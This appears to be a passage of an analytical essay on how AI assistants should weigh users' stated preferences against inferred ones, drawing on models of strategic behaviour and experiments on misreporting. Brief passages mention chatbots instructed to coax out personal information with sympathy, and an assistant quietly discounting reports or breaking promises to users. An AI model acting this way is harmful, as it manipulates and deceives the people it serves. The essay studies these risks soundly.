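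The decision-maker must then keep the weight at 0.59 even when the data favor a higher one. At 0.59, people distort their conduct so little that a weight of 0.74 would predict best. Switching to 0.74 would reduce the loss to 0.258 if nobody expected it. If people expected the decision-maker to follow the data each time, the weight would return to 0.68 and the loss to 0.318. A developer follows the data in this way by routinely retraining an assistant on recent data and adopting whatever weights predict best.

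In this case commitment lowers the loss by only about 9%. When natural conduct is unrelated to how willing people are to distort it, the best weight is never more than about a fifth below the fixed point, however easy the conduct is to distort. Commitment can lower the loss much more if the people with the lowest natural conduct are also the most willing to distort it. In an extreme version of that case, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring conduct, while the best committed policy is nearly perfect.

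Competition can also remove the benefit. Frankel and Kartik point out that if one bank among many underuses credit scores, it merely makes worse loans than its competitors. Borrowers keep gaming their scores because the other banks still rely on them. Similarly, if several assistants used the same browsing history, one of them couldn't get users to browse more honestly by promising to rely on that history less.

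### Why less weight can mean more exaggeration

This seems to contradict what happens when an assistant discounts reports, where a lower weight leads users to exaggerate more. The results differ because the people want different things. Borrowers in Frankel and Kartik's model always want a better score, so they distort their conduct until the effort outweighs the gain. When the weight falls, each bit of distortion gains them less, so they distort less. The user of a digest wants exactly 6 items, so when the weight falls they have to exaggerate more to get 6.

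Effort matters too. Saying 4 instead of 6 is as easy as telling the truth, but skipping gossip for a week is not. Suppose that misleading the assistant by e items adds e² to the user's loss, and that their taste differs from the assistant's estimate by g. With a weight of w on the evidence they control, they do best to mislead it by

e = w(1 − w)g/(w² + 1)

For a user who wants 6 when the assistant has estimated 8, this gives:

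| Weight on the user's evidence | What they convey if misleading is free | What they convey if it takes effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.8 |

When misleading takes effort, the user misleads more at first as the weight falls, because more is needed to have the same effect. As the weight falls below about 0.41, the user misleads less, because misleading has too little effect to be worth much effort. If misleading takes no effort, its amount is limited only by the end of the scale.

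So an assistant should make different promises about statements and conduct. It may do best to promise a lower weight on conduct than the data justify, such as 0.59 instead of 0.74. But it has to promise a higher weight on statements than the data justify, because users report sincerely only if they can count on a weight of 1, at least within a fixed range.

### Declaring the rule first

Cen and colleagues assume in their model of online platforms that the platform commits to its policy. It first declares how it will interpret what users do and what it will recommend in response. Each user then chooses how to behave, knowing the full rule.

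One paper gives the example of a film service that recognizes three kinds of viewer: those who like only horror, those who like only comedy, and those who like everything. One user loves horror and also enjoys a few comedies. If they click on whatever they like, the service classifies them as liking everything, and half of its recommendations are comedies. If they ignore the comedies they enjoy, the service classifies them as a horror fan and recommends almost only horror. The user prefers these recommendations, and the service gets more clicks, though it no longer has evidence that the user likes comedies.

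Delaying the use of new data doesn't help in this model, because users care about what the service eventually recommends, not how soon. Adding a fourth kind of viewer can backfire. The service may then detect that a user is pretending without being able to identify their actual taste, so the user has to distort their behavior even more to get what they want.

Cen and colleagues define a platform as trustworthy if users have no reason to behave strategically and if a user who does what they like at each moment gets at least a minimum benefit in the long run. The second condition is necessary because a service that recommended only films everyone hates would meet the first.

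They recommend reducing what users gain from strategic behavior instead of making it harder. One way is to let users choose between several algorithms, as Twitter did by offering personalized, chronological and trending feeds. Users can then switch feeds themselves if their mood changes and the platform doesn't notice. The other is to let users give meaningful feedback, so that they can correct a misunderstanding directly.

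In the model, the platform follows its declared rule and users understand it. Cen and colleagues expect the problems to be worse when users don't fully understand the rule. Offering a choice of algorithms also helps with this if some of them are simple. Anyone can see whether a feed is in chronological order, but users can't tell by looking whether a personalized feed has given their complaint the promised weight.

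### What OpenAI has published

Companies that make AI assistants can publish their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Several instructions in the October 27, 2025 version bear on what a model should do when a user's words conflict with the model's own estimate.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. A user's request ranks above the many default behaviors that OpenAI calls guidelines, such as those about style. Contextual cues or a user's history can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override other defaults. This ranking favours deferring to a user who explicitly asks for 6 gossip items when their reading history suggests 8, because the request is an instruction and the history is only context.

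OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction, including what the user's history suggests about it, and not to apply an instruction they suspect is a mistake. A model that had seen someone read 8 items every day might suspect that a request for 6 was a slip. In such cases OpenAI wants it to lean towards asking before it does anything that could have bad consequences. The model may also push back if a request seems to be against the user's interests, while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". A model that followed this would tell the user that it thought 8 would be better, and then send 6.

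The closest thing to a commitment covers tasks that a model carries out by itself, such as booking a trip. The user and the model agree beforehand on what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI doesn't allow the model to go beyond the agreement, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. The two-week assistant couldn't make this kind of promise. OpenAI also wants these agreements in a structured format, so that software can enforce them and people can audit them.

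OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue aims of their own, including revenue for the company, which gives them less reason to break promises. If a model follows this rule, it has one less source of disagreement with users, although its judgment of what is good for them could still differ from theirs.

OpenAI can change these rules, and its *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The summaries of the last two mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with small edits. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists the ability to revise the document as one of its three criteria for success. It also argues that publishing rules constrains a company, because it then has to make any change explicit. This puts OpenAI in a similar position to Doval and Skreta's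 designer, who can commit for now but not for later. Users might find out that the policy had changed, but by then they would already have told the assistant their preferences under the old policy.

### Obstacles to a credible promise

Users often can't tell whether an assistant has honoured a denial. Suppose the supply of gossip makes the number of items in the digest vary by about 2 from day to day. A user who asks for 6 would need to count for about 16 days to distinguish an average of 7 clearly from chance. If the assistant's inference affects the tone of its advice, the user has nothing to count. Asking the assistant may not help either. In the simulated conversations described earlier, models that correctly answered direct questions about the user still showed the stereotype in stories about the user.

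Detection doesn't have to be very reliable, though, if the company cares about its future with users. In the two-week example, breaking the promise by surprise saves the assistant 4. If users find out, it loses an extra 8 in every later two-week period. With ten periods ahead, it does better by keeping the promise if the chance of discovery is above 5%. Journalists and researchers who compare many accounts could plausibly detect a broken promise that often, even if no individual user could.

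A promise to users also has to hold after the model is replaced. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. A user may have been frank with the old model because they had learned how it treated what they said, but the new model has the same conversation and may treat what they said differently. The ratchet effect can therefore occur when one model learns a user's preferences and another acts on them.

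Users may not be able to tell from a model's name which version they are using. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding product. A user who had tested how one version responded to denials couldn't assume that the other would respond the same way.

A company can also break a promise by accident. In early 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking on some settings, and unintentionally shortened it on the "Extended" setting too. It restored the Extended setting on February 4.

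Training may not produce the behavior a company describes. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and gives four reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the document, can accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and can't cover every situation. Models can also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in a new situation. For example, a model trained on many corrections about news topics might learn to accept those, but keep its own estimate of a user's politics after the user corrects it.

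OpenAI has published tests that compare its models' behaviour with the document, and reports that newer models comply more often. But such tests cover a wide range of rules with few examples. To find out whether a model honours denials, a tester would have to let it form an inference, deny the inference, and then check whether it still affects the model's later answers to indirect questions.

These obstacles are smaller when the promise doesn't depend on the model. A few lines of ordinary software can count the gossip items in a digest and remove any above the number the user set. It works the same way whichever model wrote the digest and however that model was trained. OpenAI notes that the *Model Spec* covers only the model, while memory and users' custom instructions belong to the product around it. A company could most easily put a binding rule in that surrounding product.

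### Profiles that users can edit

One such rule could use a profile that shows users what the assistant has inferred and lets them change it. For example, a user who sees "gossip: 8" can change it to 6 and check later that it is still 6. This is a more lasting version of the feedback that Cen and colleagues recommend, because the entry stays in place even when the company replaces the model.

A profile could also help users find out how much weight the assistant gives to what they report. If they change the entry from 8 to 4 and the digest shrinks by four items, the assistant is deferring to them. If it shrinks by two, the assistant is giving the entry only half weight. Users would have to accept a few days of unsuitable digests to run this test, and it works only if the assistant isn't changing anything else at the same time.

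But the profile shows what the assistant has stored, which may differ from what it uses. The profile could display 6 while the assistant still consults the reading history behind the original 8. A company could prevent this by replacing the history with the profile, so that the part of the system that compiles the digest receives only the profile entry. The assistant would then lose other information in the history, such as which celebrities the user likes to read about.

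A visible profile may also discourage honesty about embarrassing tastes. Someone who doesn't mind receiving 6 gossip items may mind a page that lists gossip among their interests, especially if they share the account with their family. They might delete the entry and hope that the assistant infers the interest again.

For most other users, the assistant should not re-estimate an entry after the user has corrected it. If it keeps updating the profile from what they read, an entry corrected to 6 may rise back to 8 because they still tap on headlines while waiting for the train. The company could lock any entry a user has edited, so that the assistant can suggest a change but not make one. Without the lock, a user who corrects 8 to 6 and finds 8 there again a month later will probably enter 4.

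## How far users respond to these incentives

A user who sees an 8 reappear in their profile and enters 4 has formed a belief about the assistant's policy, acted on it, and been willing to lie. The formal models assume that users do all of this whenever it benefits them. In practice, many people try to steer algorithms, but they often have to guess how the algorithms work. Some stay honest when a lie would get them more, and others misreport their preferences even when honesty would serve them best.

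### What users think the algorithm does

Few users see the policy they face stated, so they infer it from what they receive. Haupt and colleagues found that the 100 TikTok users they studied had developed "folk theories" of this kind. One user thought a type of video kept appearing because it was similar to the eating-challenge videos they already watched.

The survey also asked which videos participants would watch if they wanted more sport or less make-up. To get more sport, most chose videos about beard-cutting and weight loss. To get less make-up, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices in terms of which topics are traditionally for men or for women. These users largely agreed about how to steer TikTok, but that doesn't show that TikTok works this way, and watching beard-cutting videos to get football may only bring more beard-cutting videos.

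Haupt and colleagues also asked what participants would do with a private mode that had no effect on their recommendations. Nine said they would watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, and nine said they would explore more. These 18 seem to have an outcome motive for holding back. Another ten said they would watch things they didn't want anyone to associate with them, which is an image motive. Most of the rest said they would change nothing.

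Some users also try to influence what other people see. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content to change other people's feeds. Activists, for example, may boost posts that they believe a platform suppresses. If an assistant learns from many users at once, some of them may misreport their preferences for reasons unrelated to their own digest.

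### The music-player experiment

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* measured both how people behaved and how they said they behaved. The researchers recruited 750 people to use a custom music player and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each one.

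The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing about how the algorithm worked. The player chose every song in these sessions at random, so differences in behavior couldn't be a reaction to better or worse recommendations.

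Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who were told that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages put it nearer 1.8. Participants who were told nothing averaged about nine. They were instructed to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify, so they probably assumed that likes mattered to some extent.

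Expecting recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and use the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song, which suggests that they gave up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. Expecting recommendations increased likes and dislikes by 4.7 among people who often used music services, compared with 1.5 among people who rarely used them.

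The researchers argue that the results can't all be due to participants pressing "like" more often because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Participants who heard about listening time used likes and dislikes less, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. Each participant also saw only one description of the study's purpose, so those expecting recommendations had little reason to guess that the researchers were looking for more clicks. Younger people responded to the prospect of recommendations more by skipping songs quickly, and older people more by using likes and dislikes, even though both groups had read the same instructions.

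These arguments make simple obedience unlikely, but another result is harder to explain by self-interest. The description of the algorithm seemed to change behavior about as much among people who expected no recommendations as among those who expected some. If participants were steering the algorithm for their own benefit, the description should have mattered more to those with something to gain. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that participants brought habits and assumptions from other services, but some may just have wanted to make themselves clear to whoever was listening.

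Pressing "like" more often isn't necessarily a misreport. Someone who presses "like" on every song they enjoy, instead of half of them, gives the algorithm better information. The researchers didn't know the participants' real tastes, so they couldn't tell how many of the extra likes were false, but at least a few were. Two participants said they had pressed "like" on a Blink-182 song they didn't enjoy, one to get more rock and the other to get more punk.

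Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clearly describing this in daily life, 28% as not describing it, and the rest as unclear. The 47% is rough because it averages ten classifications that varied widely, and because the question itself suggested examples. Some participants ignored songs they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. Another regularly clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, so that the site couldn't pigeonhole them. A user like this might deny an assistant's inference because it was right.

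The researchers didn't test whether any of this got people better recommendations. Often it may not, since people aren't good at judging what an algorithm will do for them. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, for instance, subjects did little better than chance at picking the AI agent that would serve them best.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that most users won't behave strategically, but allows that people may deliberately give inaccurate answers to questions about their preferences. A denial resembles such an answer. It also takes less effort than trying to influence recommendations by listening to a song one hates.

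### Exaggerating differences

In Haupt and colleagues' model, users with minority tastes exaggerate their preference for niche videos so that the system will recognize them. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two kinds of user, this exaggeration harms other people with the same tastes. A system trained on exaggerated viewing histories predicts that fans of niche videos will watch nothing else, so it is less likely to recognize a fan who also watches a few popular videos.

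Exaggerated reports could harm honest users in the same way. Suppose an assistant has inferred that a group of users wants 8 gossip items, and it gives their own reports half weight. Those who want 7 learn to say 6, and those who want 6 learn to say 4. If the developers then correct for the exaggeration, the assistant will take 6 to mean 7, and an honest user who wants 6 will get too much gossip.

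The model predicts the exaggeration on the assumption that users understand the recommendation policy perfectly. The survey includes examples of exaggeration but doesn't show how common it is. Much of what participants did to shape their feeds could be honest. For example, 21% made sure to watch the kinds of video they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar feedback. But a few said they watched or clicked "like" on videos they didn't enjoy.

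### Misreporting when honesty is best

If users don't always lie when it pays, one might hope that they at least tell the truth when that pays. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with a popular method for getting people to report probabilities honestly. Subjects learned the probability π that a hidden urn was red instead of blue, and then had to report it. If they reported q, they won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue. Their overall chance of winning was therefore

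1 − π + π² − (q − π)²

A subject's chance of winning was highest when the reported probability of red, q, equaled the actual probability, π. A misreport lowered that chance by the square of the error, and the user's loss under deference has the same quadratic form. If the probability of red was 80%, a subject who reported it honestly won 84% of the time, and one who reported 70% won 83% of the time.

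The researchers told all the subjects that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Also showing subjects the exact chance of winning attached to each report nearly doubled the rate of misreporting, from 21.7% among those who didn't see these numbers to 41.5% among those who did.

The subjects who saw the numbers tended to shift their reports towards 50%. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. This reduces the overall chance of winning because the urn is four times as likely to be red, but the larger gain if it is blue makes the lower report look attractive. Subjects in another group learned their chances of winning only from the results of each round, and their rate of misreporting rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

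Confusion about the task can't explain this pattern, because the subjects who didn't see the numbers did the same task. When Danz and colleagues dropped the reporting task and let subjects choose between the same pairs of chances, most still didn't pick the best pair. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. The problem also extends beyond one method. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed other experiments and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports.

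Deference is easier to understand than the urn task because it involves no gamble. Charging users when their report disagrees with an inference is more like the urn task, because they have to weigh a likely outcome against an unlikely one. Krajbich et al.'s subjects stayed honest under such a scheme, but only after a training session and a quiz. The Bayesian truth serum is even harder to understand, and it did not make people more candid in Neville and Williams's test.

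Telling users that honesty is their best choice, without showing them the arithmetic, might therefore be better. But this works only if they believe it, and a company whose assistant quietly discounted their reports could say the same.

Misreporting also occurs when much more is at stake. Many school systems, and the scheme that assigns new doctors to American hospitals, use deferred acceptance. Applicants rank the places they want, and each is first considered for their top choice. Each school or hospital provisionally accepts the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants are then considered for their next choice, where they can still displace someone who ranked that place higher.

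An applicant who prefers a competitive hospital but has a better chance at a second one might rank the second first for fear of losing both. But if the competitive hospital rejects them, the second considers them exactly as if they had ranked it first. Putting the second hospital first therefore can't improve their chances there, and may lose them the place they wanted most.

In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a similar task for money, just after the students had been through the real match. Although honesty was the best strategy, 23% misreported their preferences.

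*Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* examines real applications for obvious misreports, such as ranking a place without a scholarship above the same place with one. This method probably misses some misreports, because an applicant who ranks a safer programme first leaves no such evidence. Surveys showed fewer obvious misreports than the applications did. If users of recommendation systems are equally reluctant to admit misreporting, or equally forgetful, surveys may understate how often they do it.

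In an experiment with real goods, *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023) found that about 20% of participants ranked first an item they valued at least $2 less than their favourite. Some of these rankings were probably mistakes, since people with low scores on a reasoning test were less truthful under one of the procedures. Others may have been deliberate, because people might enjoy an item more if they ranked it first, and so put one they expect to get at the top of the list.

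Some users may similarly haggle with a deferring assistant out of habit, but they can see the result the next morning and change their request. Most applicants to schools and hospitals can't try again so easily.

### Reluctance to lie

Many people dislike lying even when it pays. In a common experiment, subjects roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting certain numbers. The researchers can't tell whether any one subject lied, but they can estimate how much the group lied because they know how often each number should come up. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) cites a review of 90 papers on such experiments, with about 40,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

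Brown and colleagues tested whether this reluctance depends on how a false answer is worded. In each round, two workers privately learned whether they were beginners or experts, and then each sent a message. If a beginner sent the expert's message, their own pay didn't change, but the other worker got $2 more and a third person got $2 less. Two beginners would therefore each be better off if both sent it.

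Some subjects had to type "I am an expert" to send the expert's message, while others typed "Option B", which had the same effect. Beginners sent the message about 80% of the time when it was called "Option B", but only 35% of the time when it was an explicit lie. In another version with neutral labels, the researchers added a third option that made sending the false message slightly risky. This lowered the rate by only 12 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. But the risk was worth only a few cents on average, so the experiment doesn't show that wording matters more than incentives in general.

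The experiment is weaker evidence about users who would gain directly from a lie, because beginners could benefit only if the other worker lied too. The die-roll experiments are better evidence about those users. People may also feel freer to tell a lie about gossip, because it takes nothing from anyone they can see, whereas the beginners' lies took money from another person.

To see how reluctance to lie would affect the digest, suppose that any misreport adds a fixed amount L to the user's loss. For a user who wants 6 items when the assistant has inferred 8, honesty under discounting results in a loss of

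4(1 − w)²

where w is the weight on the report. As long as the scale allows enough exaggeration, lying reduces this loss to 0. The user therefore stays honest if L is greater than 0.16 at a weight of 0.8, 1 at a weight of 0.5, or 2.25 at a weight of 0.25. So even a mild dislike of lying could keep reports honest if the assistant discounts them only slightly. It would also lead users who aren't embarrassed to answer an overriding assistant honestly, because they would gain nothing by lying to it.

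The wording of the assistant's question could affect how honestly users answer. If the assistant asks how many gossip items a user would like, a user who wants 6 and answers "4" has made a false statement. If it offers a slider marked "less" and "more", the user can move it further than they really want without stating anything false. Similarly, participants in Köbis and colleagues' study were much less honest when they could turn a dial towards profit than when they had to write out a rule in order to cheat.

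But an explicit question may make embarrassed users less honest, because typing "I want six pieces of celebrity gossip every morning" is probably harder for them than moving a slider. So explicit wording should help most with users who are bargaining, and could backfire with those protecting their image.

The assistant's policy might also change what users regard as a lie. Few people would call an opening offer for a piano a lie, even if the buyer is willing to pay more. If users come to see their reports as bids that the assistant will mark down, they may no longer feel obliged to report their preferences honestly.

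### Evidence from AI assistants

We found no experiment that varies how an assistant treats denials and measures how honestly users then report their preferences, though one may exist. We also found no study of how often people misdescribe themselves to chatbots to get better answers, for example by claiming to be a nurse to get more detail about a drug. The closest evidence comes from the job applicants who try to seem analytical to an AI assessor, but they are trying to get a job rather than a more useful reply.

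*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, most of which had instructions to draw out personal information. These chatbots learned more about their users than the ordinary ones did, and a sympathetic manner was especially effective. The experiment shows that a chatbot's behavior affects how much people tell it, but the researchers didn't measure whether what people disclosed was true, and none of the chatbots' strategies involved disputing what users said about themselves.

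Evidence from music players and hospital applications may not carry over to conversations with an assistant. Denying an inference takes only a sentence, which is easier than misreporting a preference by sitting through unwanted videos. But the denial may also be an explicit lie, which Brown and colleagues' subjects were reluctant to tell. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

Researchers could test this by assigning preferences, as the urn and brain-scan experiments did. They could tell participants that 6 gossip items would earn them the most money, and that their pay would fall with the square of any error. An assistant would then guess 8, and participants could reply in their own words. The assistant would defer to some participants, override others, and average its guess with the number the rest gave. If participants knew the policy and cared only about money, they should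 say 6 to the deferring assistant and 4 to the averaging one. The researchers could also leave some participants to work out the policy for themselves, and count the rounds before their answers changed. This wouldn't measure embarrassment, because participants would have no reason to be ashamed of a preference they were assigned.
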